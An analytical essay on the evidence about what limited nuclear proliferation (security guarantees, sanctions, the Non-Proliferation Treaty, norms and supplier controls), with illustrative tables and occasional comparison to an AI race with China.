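| Protected, dangerous region | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Protected, calm region | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Unprotected, dangerous region | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Unprotected, calm region | 400 | 4 | 1% |

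Protection halves the chance that a country starts a nuclear weapons programme in a given year, within both dangerous and calm regions. This is a hazard ratio of 0.5, where 1 would mean that protection made no difference. When all regions are combined, protection appears to reduce the risk by about 70 per cent, since protected countries start a programme in 0.8 per cent of years and unprotected ones in 2.8 per cent. That figure overstates the effect because most protected countries are in calm regions, where fewer governments would want a bomb anyway.

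The same ratio gives a larger percentage-point reduction where the starting risk is higher. Over 20 years, protection would cut the chance that a country starts a programme from 56 to 33 per cent if the country is threatened, and from 18 to 10 per cent if it is in a calm region.

The table also shows how a selection effect arises. If protection had made no difference, the protected countries would have started 16 programmes instead of eight. The eight that never began do not appear in any list of weapons programmes. A researcher who studied only countries with programmes would therefore see the eight protected states that went ahead but miss those that protection dissuaded, and might conclude that protection is useless. Sanctions can look useless for the same reason, if the threat of them has already deterred the governments that would have given in.

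### What the early studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset of 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 that records whether each was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. Using hazard models and a multinomial logit, which estimates the probability of each of several outcomes, they found that proliferation was associated with a country's level of economic development, the threats it faced, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak links to the world economy.

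Singh and Way reported which variables were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to look important by chance alone, but their results do not readily show which of these matters most. A significant variable can change the yearly risk very little. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, found it hard to work out the variables' relative weight when they rebuilt the analysis as a Bayesian network, a model made of linked probabilities.

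Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) distinguishes between having a weapons programme and having a weapon. They tested measures of technical capability, economic strength, conventional and nuclear threats, protection by a nuclear ally, domestic politics and treaty membership. They found that security worries and technical capability help to explain which states start a programme, while economic strength and domestic politics matter alongside security for possession. Technical capability therefore matters, as the forecasters of the 1950s believed, but it is one influence among several.

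The two studies reach the same finding on security threats, though they disagree about some basic facts. In *Codebook and Data Notes*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) explain how they dated each programme. They left out Australia and Egypt, which had both at least considered building a bomb.

### Criticism and replies

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) lists such choices first among five problems with this kind of research. Nobody knows exactly when most secret programmes began or ended, yet researchers seldom check whether different dates would change their results. In the invented table, if historians found two more programmes among protected countries in calm regions, the hazard ratio there would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, halving the apparent benefit of protection.

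Montgomery and Sagan also object that the studies leave out prestige and the influence of nuclear bureaucracies, and use crude proxies for concepts that are hard to measure. They think researchers often choose methods and datasets for convenience rather than suitability. Some findings only confirm what everybody already believed, and others leave out evidence that policymakers need.

The small number of cases makes all of this worse. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that with so few successful programmes, adding or removing a handful of events can change the substance of a result. Thousands of country-years in a dataset add little information, because Sweden in 1956 is much like Sweden in 1955. Studies are limited by the number of events, and there are only 17 programmes and ten cases of a country building a bomb.

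Mark Bell went further in 2016, testing the explanations in three ways across 31 variables. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates a variable's effect in many versions of a model to see whether it survives when the other variables change. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and tests how well it predicts the rest. Random forests repeatedly split the data to find complicated patterns that a simpler model would miss. None of the variables consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

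Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, accept most of this and think that experts in the field already knew it. They stress Bell's point that a weak correlation does not prove that a policy had no effect, because a bad measure can hide a real cause. Solingen's theory is that governments that want to open their economies to the world tend to give up nuclear ambitions, and researchers often test it with trade figures. South Korea's president Park Chung-hee chose to open the economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so trade figures would have wrongly counted him among leaders who favored a closed economy.

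Solingen and Malnight defend careful comparison of individual countries, which can trace how a decision came about. They also doubt that adding country-years helps much, since the observations are not independent. This is a good reason to read the case histories, but their preferred explanation still suffers from a shortage of cases because it rests on the same few dozen countries.

Some quantitative researchers have responded by making prediction their aim. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, judged rival theories by how well each forecast cases not used to fit the model, as Bell demands. They used the results to look for "triggers", the conditions in which a country that already has the technology is most likely to start a weapons effort. Knowing these triggers would be more useful to a government than knowing why proliferation happens in general.

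PNNL ran a similar test, called "back-casting", in which it gave its model facts about a country in a past year and compared the prediction with the stage that Singh and Way had recorded. The researchers acknowledged that the models were imperfectly calibrated. Because Singh and Way's data were also used to build the models, agreement is weaker evidence than success on unseen cases would be.

*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow, 2024) offers one reason the older models predict badly. Kaplow fitted models to one period at a time, tested them on other periods, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted. A model that treats 1950 and 2000 alike averages over these differences. This partly excuses the earlier studies, but it also means that a pattern from one nuclear period may not hold in the next, let alone for another technology.

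### Reasoning from ten acquisitions

The finding that a country's ability to build nuclear weapons is a poor guide to its intent rests on Miller's 199 judgements and on long lists of named countries that never built a bomb, not on the ten acquisitions. It would hold even if a few programmes were coded differently. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, drew a similar lesson from two volumes of research on forecasting. New nuclear states have been rare, and the evidence does not support the common fear that one new nuclear state sets off a chain of others.

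The success rate of programmes is much less certain. Ten of the 17 succeeded, or 59 per cent, but if the programmes were draws from a stable process, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 82 per cent. In some of the seven failures, the government changed its mind, so the rate for states that kept trying must be higher. It is hard to say how much higher, because historians often judge a government's determination by whether it finished.

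The statistics do not show how many bombs any one policy prevented. Security threats have the widest support as a cause of proliferation, since both early studies identified them using somewhat different methods, but Bell's tests leave even that link uncertain.

Fewer states built nuclear weapons than Kennedy warned, mostly because governments that could have built a bomb did not try. A country as committed to catching up in AI as China is more comparable to the 17 states that launched nuclear weapons programmes.

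## Security guarantees, sanctions, treaties and norms

Some governments never tried to build a bomb because other countries dissuaded them. The United States promised to defend some of them, threatened others with the loss of trade and aid, and joined the Soviet Union in drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has since signed. These policies mainly affected governments' desire for a bomb, not their ability to make one. The delay is permanent if a government gives up the idea for good, but it may last only a few years if the government is just pausing, and outsiders may not learn for decades which has happened.

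### Promises of protection

A nuclear umbrella is a security guarantee from a state with nuclear weapons. Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, describes two ways it could limit the spread of the bomb. An enemy gains less from threatening a protected state, so it has less reason to build nuclear weapons, and the protected government feels safe enough to do without them. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs argue that a state is willing to build a bomb only when it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection.

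Promises of protection are hard to make credible, because keeping one could lead to the destruction of the protector's own cities. Throughout the Cold War, Europeans wondered whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Denis Healey estimated that a five per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that the Europeans would need 95 per cent to feel safe. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), Washington tried to reassure its allies by stationing thousands of troops on their soil, so that any large Soviet attack would involve Americans from the start, and by giving NATO allies a view of its nuclear planning.

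Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, found that states protected by a security guarantee were significantly less likely to explore, pursue or acquire a nuclear weapon. Earlier researchers had treated guarantees as one variable among many, but Bleek and Lorber made them the main subject of a statistical study of many countries. They also followed South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s.

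Other researchers have reached different answers. According to Narang, Singh and Way found that a pact with a nuclear-armed ally made a state less likely to acquire a bomb, as did Jo and Gartzke, but neither pair found a reliable link between such pacts and whether a state tried to acquire one. Matthew Fuhrmann in 2009, and Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt in 2010, found that protected states were more likely to start a programme or get a weapon. Narang attributes the conflicting results partly to differences in method and in the countries and years studied. He adds that most estimates point towards less proliferation, but their margins of error are too wide to rule out no effect.

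His own explanation is that some pacts are better designed than others. Using defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, he found that protected states spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a bomb when their pact set out precisely when it applied and closely integrated the two armed forces. This may overstate the effect of a pact's design, since a protector is more likely to sign a detailed pact with an ally it already intends to defend. The results also depend heavily on how countries are classified. Narang counts South Korea and Taiwan among the states that did not pursue nuclear weapons, while other scholars treat both as leading examples of countries whose programmes the United States shut down.

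Etel Solingen doubts that security guarantees explain much nuclear restraint. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) reports her argument that superpower backing did not stop North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan from wanting a bomb, and that Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a protector. The second group shows only that restraint is possible without a guarantee. The first is stronger evidence that guarantees do little, although the superpowers' commitments to those countries were very different. Israel, for example, has never had a mutual defence treaty with the United States.

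Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, accepts that alliances help but thinks scholars have overrated them. He finds that more than half of the states that ever considered nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States. Five of 14 NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s, against one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Britain and France built them. These counts are weak evidence of whether protection works, since America's allies were also richer and better able to build a bomb, but they do show that a signed treaty was often not enough to keep a state from considering one.

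In Lanoszka's theory, allies judge a security guarantee mainly by the protector's troops on their territory, because written commitments are vague and no court can enforce them. Those troops would have to fight, and anyone can count them. Nuclear weapons stationed there matter less. When the protector withdraws large numbers of troops without agreement, or seems about to, the ally starts to hedge.

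South Korea fits this account well. The Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 American soldiers in 1971, and the South Korean government started a secret nuclear weapons programme around the same time. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw the remaining ground forces. Lanoszka writes that a South Korean nuclear scientist then suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. The only change was the plan to withdraw troops. Carter later dropped that plan, and South Korea never built a bomb.

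A guarantee can also frighten the ally it is meant to reassure. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, points out that a war over an ally's security would probably happen on or near the ally's territory, so the protector may be more willing to escalate than the ally would like. Some British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb in 1954 partly to gain influence over an American government they thought impatient for war. In 2021 Sukin gave 1,233 people in Britain a scenario in which Russia attacked a NATO member, and varied how credible the American commitment was. A credible guarantee raised their fear of an American-led escalation and their support for investing in British nuclear forces, and it did not make them feel that Britain could spend less on its own defence.

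Sukin regards Britain as a hard test because its public tolerates the use of force and its government is unusually close to Washington. But Britain already has nuclear weapons, and supporting a better arsenal is a much smaller step than supporting a first one in breach of a treaty. The evidence also comes from an online survey of the public, and no government has yet started a weapons programme mainly because it trusted its protector too much. The backfire effect is therefore better evidence that guarantees have side effects than that they fail.

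Evidence from people closer to policy contradicts this. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy experts and officials in 16 European NATO countries rated their support for their country acquiring nuclear weapons from one to five. Their average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined that the United States had announced it would not defend them or was withdrawing its forces, to 2.18 when they imagined an American threat to abandon them unless they spent more on defence, and to 2.06 when they imagined their own country doubling its defence budget without American pressure. Most named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb.

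Even after an outright abandonment, the average answer was still opposed. The sample was small, with seven people per country, and half of them had never worked in government. But the gap between the scenarios is relevant to a question Lanoszka raises, which is how a threat to abandon allies can make them give up the bomb if fear of abandonment makes them want one. One answer is that a conditional threat, unlike an unconditional withdrawal, leaves the ally a way to keep its protector.

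Allied governments now face something closer to the second situation. *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friends of the United States where people are publicly debating a nuclear option. *When Can a Nuclear Security Guarantee Prevent Allied Proliferation?* (Baillie, 2018) traces the present round of discussion in South Korea to late 2016. By May 2026 the Pentagon had cancelled the deployment of 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers to Poland, though it might still send others, while the White House insisted that the nuclear umbrella over NATO remained in place. If Lanoszka is right, allies will give more weight to the cancelled deployment than to the White House's assurance.

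Dalton thinks most allies would decide against a bomb after weighing the risks. A state needs several years to build one, and during that time its enemies can bomb or sabotage its plants and its trading partners can punish it. China has already used trade to punish South Korea and Japan over much smaller disputes. He expects some governments to wait for the American election of 2028 before choosing. None of the six has announced a weapons programme, so the debate so far is evidence that confidence in the guarantee has weakened, not that the guarantee has failed.

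### Threatening states that have something to lose

A protector can also threaten to withdraw its alliance, trade, loans or reactor fuel. Scholars long rated such sanctions poorly because the governments under them usually carried on with their programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these scholars were looking at the wrong governments. In his account, leaders consider the likely punishment before starting a programme, and a credible threat deters those who depend on the United States for trade or protection, so sanctions fall only on governments with little to lose.

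The numbers below are invented. They describe 20 governments that want a bomb and face an American threat, which all but two of them believe.

| | Dependent on the United States | Insulated from it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Start a programme despite the threat | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Stop once sanctions begin | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Carry on | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A historian who looks at the ten programmes finds that sanctions stopped three, a success rate of 30 per cent. But 13 of the 20 governments that wanted a bomb are not building one, which is 65 per cent. If Washington had punished them without any warning, all 20 would have started, and if the same 13 had then given in, the measured success rate would also have been 65 per cent. The policy looks about half as effective when governments believe the threat, because the measured rate leaves out the ten that the threat deterred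 from starting.

The same table also shows the weakness of the argument. If the ten dependent governments that never started had never wanted a bomb, the historian would see the same ten programmes and the same three that stopped, yet the threat would have prevented nothing. A list of programmes cannot show whether the other governments were deterred or never wanted a bomb, so Miller needed to compare dependent and insulated states before and after American threats became believable.

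He places that change in the late 1970s, when Congress had passed laws requiring penalties and Washington began to apply them regularly. His study combines statistics on countries across the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions episodes. He finds that only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, whereas states that relied heavily on the United States had also done so earlier. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from about the time he finished his doctorate, reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did afterwards, a fall from about one every two years to one every fifteen or more.

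Other things besides sanctions changed in those years. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald points out that exporting countries were tightening their rules on nuclear sales. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which was restraining its own allies, so a state that quarrelled with one superpower could not easily turn to the other for help with a bomb. A simpler possibility is that the governments that most wanted a bomb had already started by 1980, leaving few candidates for later years.

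These objections weaken the evidence for the size of the fall more than the evidence for its pattern. Tighter export rules should have discouraged insulated and dependent states alike, but it was the dependent ones that stopped starting programmes. Coe himself thinks the book shows convincingly that American sanctions have worked. Lanoszka has a better objection. Washington put pressure on South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so as not to alarm China and Japan, and other governments may not have learned much from it. But the laws that Congress passed were public, and leaders could read them without knowing about secret talks in Seoul.

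### South Korea and Taiwan

Both countries started programmes while they relied on the United States for their survival. In the table, they would count as the two dependent governments that misjudged the threat.

South Korea arranged in the early 1970s to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, so it can provide bomb material under a civilian label. Between 1974 and 1976 American officials warned the government that it was endangering the wider alliance and finance for its power reactors. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the plant in January 1976. Lanoszka notes that the programme was an easy target because it was at an early stage, and that American officials wanted to make an example of it. The pressure did not fully succeed, since South Korean violations of inspection rules continued into the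 early 1980s.

Taiwan took longer. By November 1973 its foreign minister was assuring American diplomats that it had decided against acquiring a reprocessing plant, but at the end of 1976 the United States had to send another team of nuclear officials. Taiwan stopped again under pressure, and its scientists later resumed work that could have led to a weapon. The effort ended in 1988, fifteen years after the foreign minister's assurance. A senior official in Taiwan's nuclear institute had defected to the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan close a research reactor.

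Miller concludes in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan, that a credible threat can stop a programme that has already begun if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. Neither condition held firmly for Pakistan. Dalton recalls that during the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear work because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan built a bomb, and its programme later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya.

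Bell and colleagues (2023), in The Washington Quarterly, add West Germany and Sweden to South Korea and Taiwan as states that the United States coerced or persuaded out of their programmes. Lanoszka would give Washington less credit for West Germany, where he thinks it had great difficulty. He concludes that preventing interest in a bomb is easier than removing it, which fits Miller's finding, although the two disagree about the strength of American pressure.

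For a threat to work, a government must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), also by Miller, argues that the United States has damaged this belief. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but stayed under sanctions until the American invasion of 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. In 2018 the Trump administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although Iran was complying. Other governments may conclude from this history that they will be punished even if they comply.

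Talk in Washington of tolerating "friendly" bombs weakens the threat to punish allies that seek them. Dalton argues that if an ally started a programme, the president would have to choose between applying the sanctions that American law requires and keeping the alliance. South Korea had good reason to expect punishment in 1975, but an ally today has less.

### Whether the treaty restrains its members

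Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no state has built a nuclear weapon while a member and under the treaty's inspections. A government that signs learns more about its neighbours and accepts a higher chance that inspectors will catch it cheating. Signing also creates groups at home with something to lose, such as the operators of nuclear power stations, who will resist a secret programme that could cut off their fuel.

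Sceptics answer that the treaty only sorts countries, because governments that never wanted a bomb sign and those that do want one stay out, so members would have behaved the same without it. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar examined which countries joined and when, using data for 1968 to 2000, in what Potter calls the most careful analysis of the question. States in calm regions, and states that would have found a bomb difficult or expensive, signed quickly, while those giving up more by signing held back. Sorting would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the treaty had no effect of its own.

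CSIS distinguishes treaty members that never wanted a bomb from members that did but signed because of pressure from allies or the offer of reactor technology. It adds a third kind, a country whose new leaders want a bomb after their predecessors signed the treaty. To leave, they would have to expel the inspectors publicly. The treaty has no effect on governments of the first kind and may have a large effect on the others, but the kinds are hard to tell apart because every government has a reason to appear uninterested.

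In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for differences between countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that did not. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year from its observable circumstances, then paired country-years that looked very similar except that one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the yearly probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

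Matching can adjust only for what researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a government's private wish for a bomb. Suppose that the treaty has no effect, that governments keen on a bomb pursue one in one year out of five, and that the others never do. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's rates, a third of the non-members would have to be keen, against about 6 per cent of the members, though the two groups look alike in every measured respect. Fuhrmann and Lupu ran a similar check and concluded that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

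A gap like that is plausible. India, Pakistan and South Africa all had weapons programmes while they were outside the treaty, and they stayed outside partly to keep the option of building a bomb. Outside pressure also complicates the estimate. South Korea ratified in 1975 under American pressure, so a statistical model that counts it as a member without a bomb will attribute the effect of that pressure to the treaty. The sixfold difference is best read as the upper end of what the treaty achieved.

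Research on the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including Fuhrmann and Lupu's, is also divided. Of the 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six found that members proliferated less, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Potter describes a study in which Philipp Bleek found that signing made no difference to whether a state began a nuclear weapons programme, but that members that had begun one were less likely to finish it. Jo and Gartzke found that membership had only a slight effect on whether states began programmes, and thought that the nuclear technology the treaty spreads had offset its restraining effect. Gartzke and Kroenig cite work by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, who found that the IAEA's technical help to its member states raised the chance of proliferation.

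*Signing Away the Bomb* (Kaplow, 2022) is the fullest recent defence of the treaty. It combines archives from a few governments with several statistical tests and concludes that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though governments punished violators unevenly and the treaty helped members build up the technology they would need for a bomb. Kaplow also complicates the sorting argument by arguing that leaders are reluctant to give up the bomb unless they expect others to do the same, so signs that the treaty is working bring in states that would otherwise have hesitated. He cites Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to ratify as examples. Kaplow (2014) applied the same reasoning to compliance, arguing that members have more reason to comply as years pass with little cheating.

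If he is right, a treaty whose first members had little interest in a bomb could still restrain later ones, because the early members supplied the reassurance. The effect can also work in reverse, since a conspicuous departure would give every member reason to trust the others' promises less.

The evidence on what inspections achieved is clearer than the evidence on whether the treaty changed states' intentions. In 1991 investigators found that Iraq, a treaty member, had hidden a programme that may have been less than a year from a test. Iraq held about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and the IAEA counts 25 as enough for a weapon. The agency then began to look for undeclared sites as well as declared ones, though it later missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors did help to expose North Korea's and Iran's programmes, and North Korea left the treaty three years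 before its first test in 2006. A determined state, meaning one that keeps going despite pressure and denial, can still get round inspection, but it must either hide its work or leave the treaty openly, and both take time.

### Norms and how little anyone has measured them

A norm is a shared expectation that a kind of conduct is unacceptable. Many diplomats believe that governments now see a new nuclear arsenal as illegitimate, whereas in the 1950s a modern state could see one as ordinary equipment. Maria Rost Rublee found evidence of this in Japan and Egypt, where signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty created offices, budgets and officials with a stake in keeping the promise not to build nuclear weapons.

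Müller and Schmidt made one of the few attempts to trace a norm across many countries. They found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They link this partly to a United Nations resolution that Ireland proposed in 1961, and think that states which became independent afterwards saw being non-nuclear as part of being a good citizen of the world. But the share is hard to interpret, because dozens of countries gained independence in these years and most were too poor to build a bomb. If 15 states out of 100 have some nuclear weapons activity, and 50 new states with none are added, the share falls from 15 to 10 per cent even if no government has changed its mind.

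Potter reports that critics find this kind of work vague about how, when and why a norm changed a decision. In most of 13 country studies by the research centre where he worked, norms alone explained little of what governments did. Solingen, who studied some of the same countries as Rublee, thinks that practical economic interests usually mattered more. Norms are also hard to measure in statistical studies, because the obvious variable, treaty membership, also reflects inspection, legal duty and fear of sanctions. Miller's theory includes this overlap, since it holds that dependent states are also the most sensitive to norms that the United States promotes.

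Leaders sometimes act on conviction. Potter, who studied the former Soviet republics that inherited nuclear weapons, found that Belarus gave them up under Stanislav Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist who thought them immoral and unnecessary. But Shushkevich also saw little value in a Belarusian nuclear force even if the country could have paid for it, so the case doesn't show how much the same moral view would have influenced a leader who felt threatened.

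### How the levers compare

The table lists the measures by the strength of the evidence that they kept states from building a bomb, strongest first.

| Lever | Whom it affected | Size of the effect | How secure the estimate is | Abstention or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions before a programme starts | States that relied on American trade or protection | New programmes fell from about one every two years to one every fifteen or more, though other causes contributed | Fair: the pattern fits, but other policies changed at the same time | Mostly abstention |
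| Security guarantee | Threatened allies that believed the promise | Estimates run from a clear reduction to an increase | Fair on direction, poor on size | Abstention for as long as the ally trusts its protector |
| Treaty and inspections | Reluctant members, and governments that inherited a signature | 1.14 against 6.65 per cent a year at most | Poor on size, because members chose to join | Abstention for some, extra time against cheats |
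| Sanctions on a programme under way | Dependent states that had misjudged the risk | Stopped a few programmes, often after several attempts | Good evidence that they rarely work on insulated states | Often time, which can become permanent |
| Norms | Perhaps states that became independent after 1961 | Unknown | Very poor | Unknown |

The effects in the table overlap, so adding them together would count some cases more than once. South Korea, for example, had a guarantee, received threats and signed the treaty within a few years, and would count as a success for each. Guarantees and threats are especially hard to separate. An American threat to withdraw protection frightened Seoul because it had protection to lose, so weakening a guarantee also weakens the threat to withdraw it.

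These policies had a more modest effect on determined states outside American influence. The clearest figure comes from North Korea, where a 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme for eight years in exchange for promised benefits that Washington repeatedly delayed. During the freeze, North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, another route to bomb material. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later. The freeze delayed the plutonium route, but North Korea may have used some of that time to develop the uranium one.

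In AI, the United States is therefore far more likely to persuade its allies than China, its main rival. China does not rely on American protection and has reason to doubt that Washington would lift restrictions if it complied. In Miller's terms, it is an insulated state with a programme under way, and sanctions have the worst record in such cases. In the nuclear age, governments' main alternative short of war against such states was to make the bomb slower and more expensive to build.

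## Supplier controls and the time taken to build a bomb

Supplier controls are agreements among exporters not to sell sensitive technology, or to sell it only under inspection. In the nuclear case, exporters mainly withheld enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make bomb material, and went on selling ordinary reactors. A determined state can still build such a plant itself or buy one on the black market, so the controls delay it by the extra time this takes.

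### Seven years, then seventeen

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Jacques Hymans timed the 17 projects in which, he judges, a country's leaders firmly decided to build a bomb. He left out countries that in his view only explored the idea, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. He timed each project from the decision until the country first tested a bomb successfully, put untested weapons into service, or gave up.

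| Project began | Succeeded, with years taken | Abandoned, with years spent | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 | Iran, 26 by 2011 |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun since then have succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Experts had expected bombs to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would have little difficulty making them. The later states also had advantages, since most had run a research reactor for years before deciding to build a weapon, and much of the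 science was public by then.

The later average rests on only three successes, so moving one country can change it substantially. Lisa Langdon Koch's thesis, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014), which lists when governments started, accelerated and slowed their programmes, dates North Korea's decision to 1968, whereas Hymans dates it to 1980. Using Koch's date moves North Korea into the early group, with a project lasting 41 years. The early average then rises to almost 12 years and the later one falls to 11 and a half, so the ten-year gap disappears. The early group's perfect success record is also fragile, since Koch's list includes Swedish and Australian programmes that began before 1970 and ended without a bomb. Hymans acknowledges that every such list is unreliable, but says the others he checked show the same trend.

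The gap also depends on the end date chosen. Hymans gives Pakistan 18 years, ending in 1990. In Koch's chronology, Pakistan made bomb-grade uranium and tested a bomb design without a nuclear explosion in 1983, and could drop a weapon from an aircraft in 1986. Ending the count in 1983 or 1986 gives 11 or 14 years.

Averaging only the successes also leaves out most of the later projects. Dividing successes by total years of effort includes them. The early states succeeded seven times in 53 years of effort, a rate of 13 per cent a year. The later ones succeeded three times in 159 years, or 2 per cent a year. This measure shows a much larger slowdown than the averages do, but it treats governments that gave up as if they had tried as hard as the others. South Korea stopped under American pressure, so its eight years of effort are little evidence of how long a South Korean bomb would have taken.

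### Bad management or tight controls

Most of the early projects were in rich or highly industrialised states, while most of the later ones were in poorer states with weaker governments. Hymans thinks this difference explains most of the slowdown, but not because the later states lacked money. Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its project in the 1980s, and on average the countries that failed had higher incomes at the start than those that succeeded.

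He blames management. Building a bomb takes thousands of scientists and engineers who check each other's work and tell their superiors when something is failing. In a country with strong institutions, he argues, politicians have much to lose by interfering in technical decisions. A dictator who rules through personal favour can overrule or frighten his engineers, and he tends to meddle more the more he wants the bomb.

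China is Hymans's most interesting case, because Mao's government interfered in almost everything else. The general in charge of the project, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists from politics, and China tested a bomb three years ahead of its original target. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, the work would still have been under way during the Cultural Revolution, when the state sent many scientists to farms. Iraq, his example of failure, produced no highly enriched uranium in nearly ten years, and the stock it tried to turn into a bomb in 1990 had come from France and Russia. Hymans therefore rejects the common view that Iraq was within months of a weapon when the Gulf War began.

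Hymans's case against the controls is mainly about timing. In his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he points out that projects had already slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections and export bans were, in his words, "quite feeble". He cites Iraq's undiscovered project as evidence of that weakness. If projects were slow while controls were weak, something else must have caused most of the slowdown.

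This argument is stronger against inspections than against limits on sales. The main exporters agreed in January 1976 to limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, fifteen years before governments tightened inspections. A refusal to sell slows a secret project even when inspectors fail to find it.

Hymans's reviewers accepted that management matters but doubted that he had shown how much. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of his book, Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest project in history under the kind of government Hymans expects to fail. He also thinks Hymans dismissed rival explanations too quickly, including how badly leaders wanted the bomb. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still made little progress. He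 suspects Iraq had too few skilled staff and too weak an industrial base. Hymans answered that institutions create tendencies, which an unusually good or bad manager can overcome, and conceded that his numerical measure of institutions was crude.

If Kampani is right about Iraq, controls and mismanagement are compatible explanations. A country without the factories and engineers to make its own equipment has to import it, so a ban on sales hurts it more than it would hurt Britain or Japan. The ten-year gap would then be the combined effect of weak organisations and restricted supply, and no one has found a way to measure precisely how much each contributed.

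### What foreign suppliers contributed

Governments that want a bomb usually get help from other states, companies and smugglers, according to Carnegie (2010), a think-tank that hosted a discussion of Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb*. Kroenig found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing a bomb, a supply of bomb-grade material, or a plant to make that material. If such help speeds up a project, withholding it should delay the project.

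Fuhrmann argues more broadly that even peaceful cooperation, such as training scientists and selling research reactors, encourages proliferation, especially when the recipient faces a security threat. Brown and Kaplow's finding on the IAEA's technical aid supports this argument. Koch, whose thesis covers every country since 1939, found that nuclear competition with a rival and previous experience of running a reactor had the greatest effect on a state's decision to start a weapons programme.

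These findings do not show how many years supplier controls add, because the researchers estimated the chance that a state starts a programme or acquires a weapon. Some of the link between help and bombs also exists because a state that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* adds that a civil programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, which also weakens the link.

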